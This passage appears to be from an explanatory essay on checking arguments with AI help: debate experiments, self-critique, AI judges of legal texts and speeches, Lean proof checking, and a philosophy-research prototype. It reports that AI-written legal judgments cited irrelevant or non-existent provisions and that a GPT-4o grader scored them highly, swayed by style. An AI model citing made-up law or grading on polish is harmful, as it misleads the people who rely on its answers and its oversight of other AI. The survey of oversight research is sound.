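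Rahman and colleagues tried both methods with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer out of two.

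| Experiment | Help from AI | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but people still made many mistakes. In the second, their final accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because people usually consult chatbots that are right much more than half the time. Someone whose adviser is right 90% of the time would make fewer mistakes by believing it than by judging debates with 70% accuracy. Debate is more useful when the reader doesn't know how much to trust the adviser.

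Reading arguments for both sides does not always help. Jain and colleagues showed people two versions of their fact-checker's output, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. This did not improve people's accuracy, and they did significantly better with search results and quotations alone. The method may have failed because neither version included a rebuttal of the other. Reading both sides can also make a settled question look open. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the confidence of participants who read arguments for both answers matched their accuracy less well.

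People may be able to supply the criticism themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment with problems from the mathematics section of the Chinese university entrance exam. People solved fewer problems than a small AI model, which got 46.1% right. When they criticised the model's answers instead, they were right 53.1% of the time.

The researchers could score all these experiments because every question had a right answer. There is no answer key for whether Martin should confess, so the experiments are evidence about soundness, not wisdom. A debate could still help him by bringing in his colleague's point of view, which the original passage left out. To get that, he should ask for the best case on each side rather than a verdict.

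### AI judges

Asking an AI system to score a text is quicker than reading a debate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system's marking with that of human experts on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. Three AI systems each wrote a legal judgment about an invented case. The exam's official jury and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark is 50 out of 100.

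| Author of the judgment | Jury's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The jury and GPT-4o disagreed most about the use of the law. The jury gave every judgment 0 out of 30 for this, because the systems had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Style seems to have been part of the problem. Even the jury thought at first that the judgments were legally valid, and changed its mind only after reading them closely.

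The experiment involved only three texts and an AI judge that is now old. AI judges can also be too harsh. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), 23 models scored 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated. The stronger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, but gave them lower scores. The best judges also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of expert human debaters, though the researchers did not check whether people did too. People had rated how good each speech was as an opening speech for one side, and a speech can be good in this sense without being sound.

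*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 models on judging which of two arguments was better in logic, persuasiveness or contribution to resolving a disagreement. The best model's agreement with human judges was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second person would have agreed with the first.

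These results are a warning to anyone who plans to use AI graders to train later AI systems, or who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark out of ten. AI systems are more useful for narrow questions with definite answers. Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and other formal details from 101 real cases with about 98% accuracy. A reader could similarly ask a chatbot to list every factual claim in an essay with the source given for it, then personally check the important ones.

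### What a proof checker can verify

Persuasive style has no effect on Lean, a computer program that checks proofs. Someone writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks every step of the proof.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician doesn't need to follow every line of a proof that Lean accepts, but she does need to check that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim and that the proof adds no unexpected assumptions. For example, if the formal definition of "prime number" includes 9, Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish the manuscript's claim about primes. She also has to judge for herself whether the theorem is worth knowing.

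Philosophical arguments are harder to translate into Lean. If someone writes the argument about regret in Lean, with the missing premise and a single symbol for "accepts", Lean will confirm that the conclusion follows. If they use one symbol for acknowledging a fact and another for ceasing to care about it, the proof will fail. So the translator has to notice the shift in meaning before Lean can help. Lean also doesn't check whether the premises are true, so it can establish that an argument is valid but not that it is sound.

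Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system that combines Lean with less formal methods. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents a prototype, Pensatura, which for now deals with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to an AI system that helped design its own tests. Pensatura coordinates AI tasks that look for sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and users can challenge that claim too. It also keeps rival interpretations of a source and uses Lean on the arguments it has translated into formal language.

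A record like this would make several of the steps easier. It would state the link between accepting the past and not dwelling on regret, which the text leaves implicit, so a reader could dispute it. But AI also writes the record, so it could leave out an important objection or clearly state a false premise. Clay wants "philosophical judgment of exceptional depth and quality" to be available on demand, and is asking philosophers to help work out when a system that provides it would count as a success.

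Justin Weinberg, who published Clay's post on Daily Nous, doubts that philosophy is a way of producing answers and worries about what such technology might replace. His doubt matters most for questions like Martin's. Pensatura might one day give Martin a sound argument that he should confess, but he still couldn't apologize sincerely to his colleague without understanding why he owes the apology.
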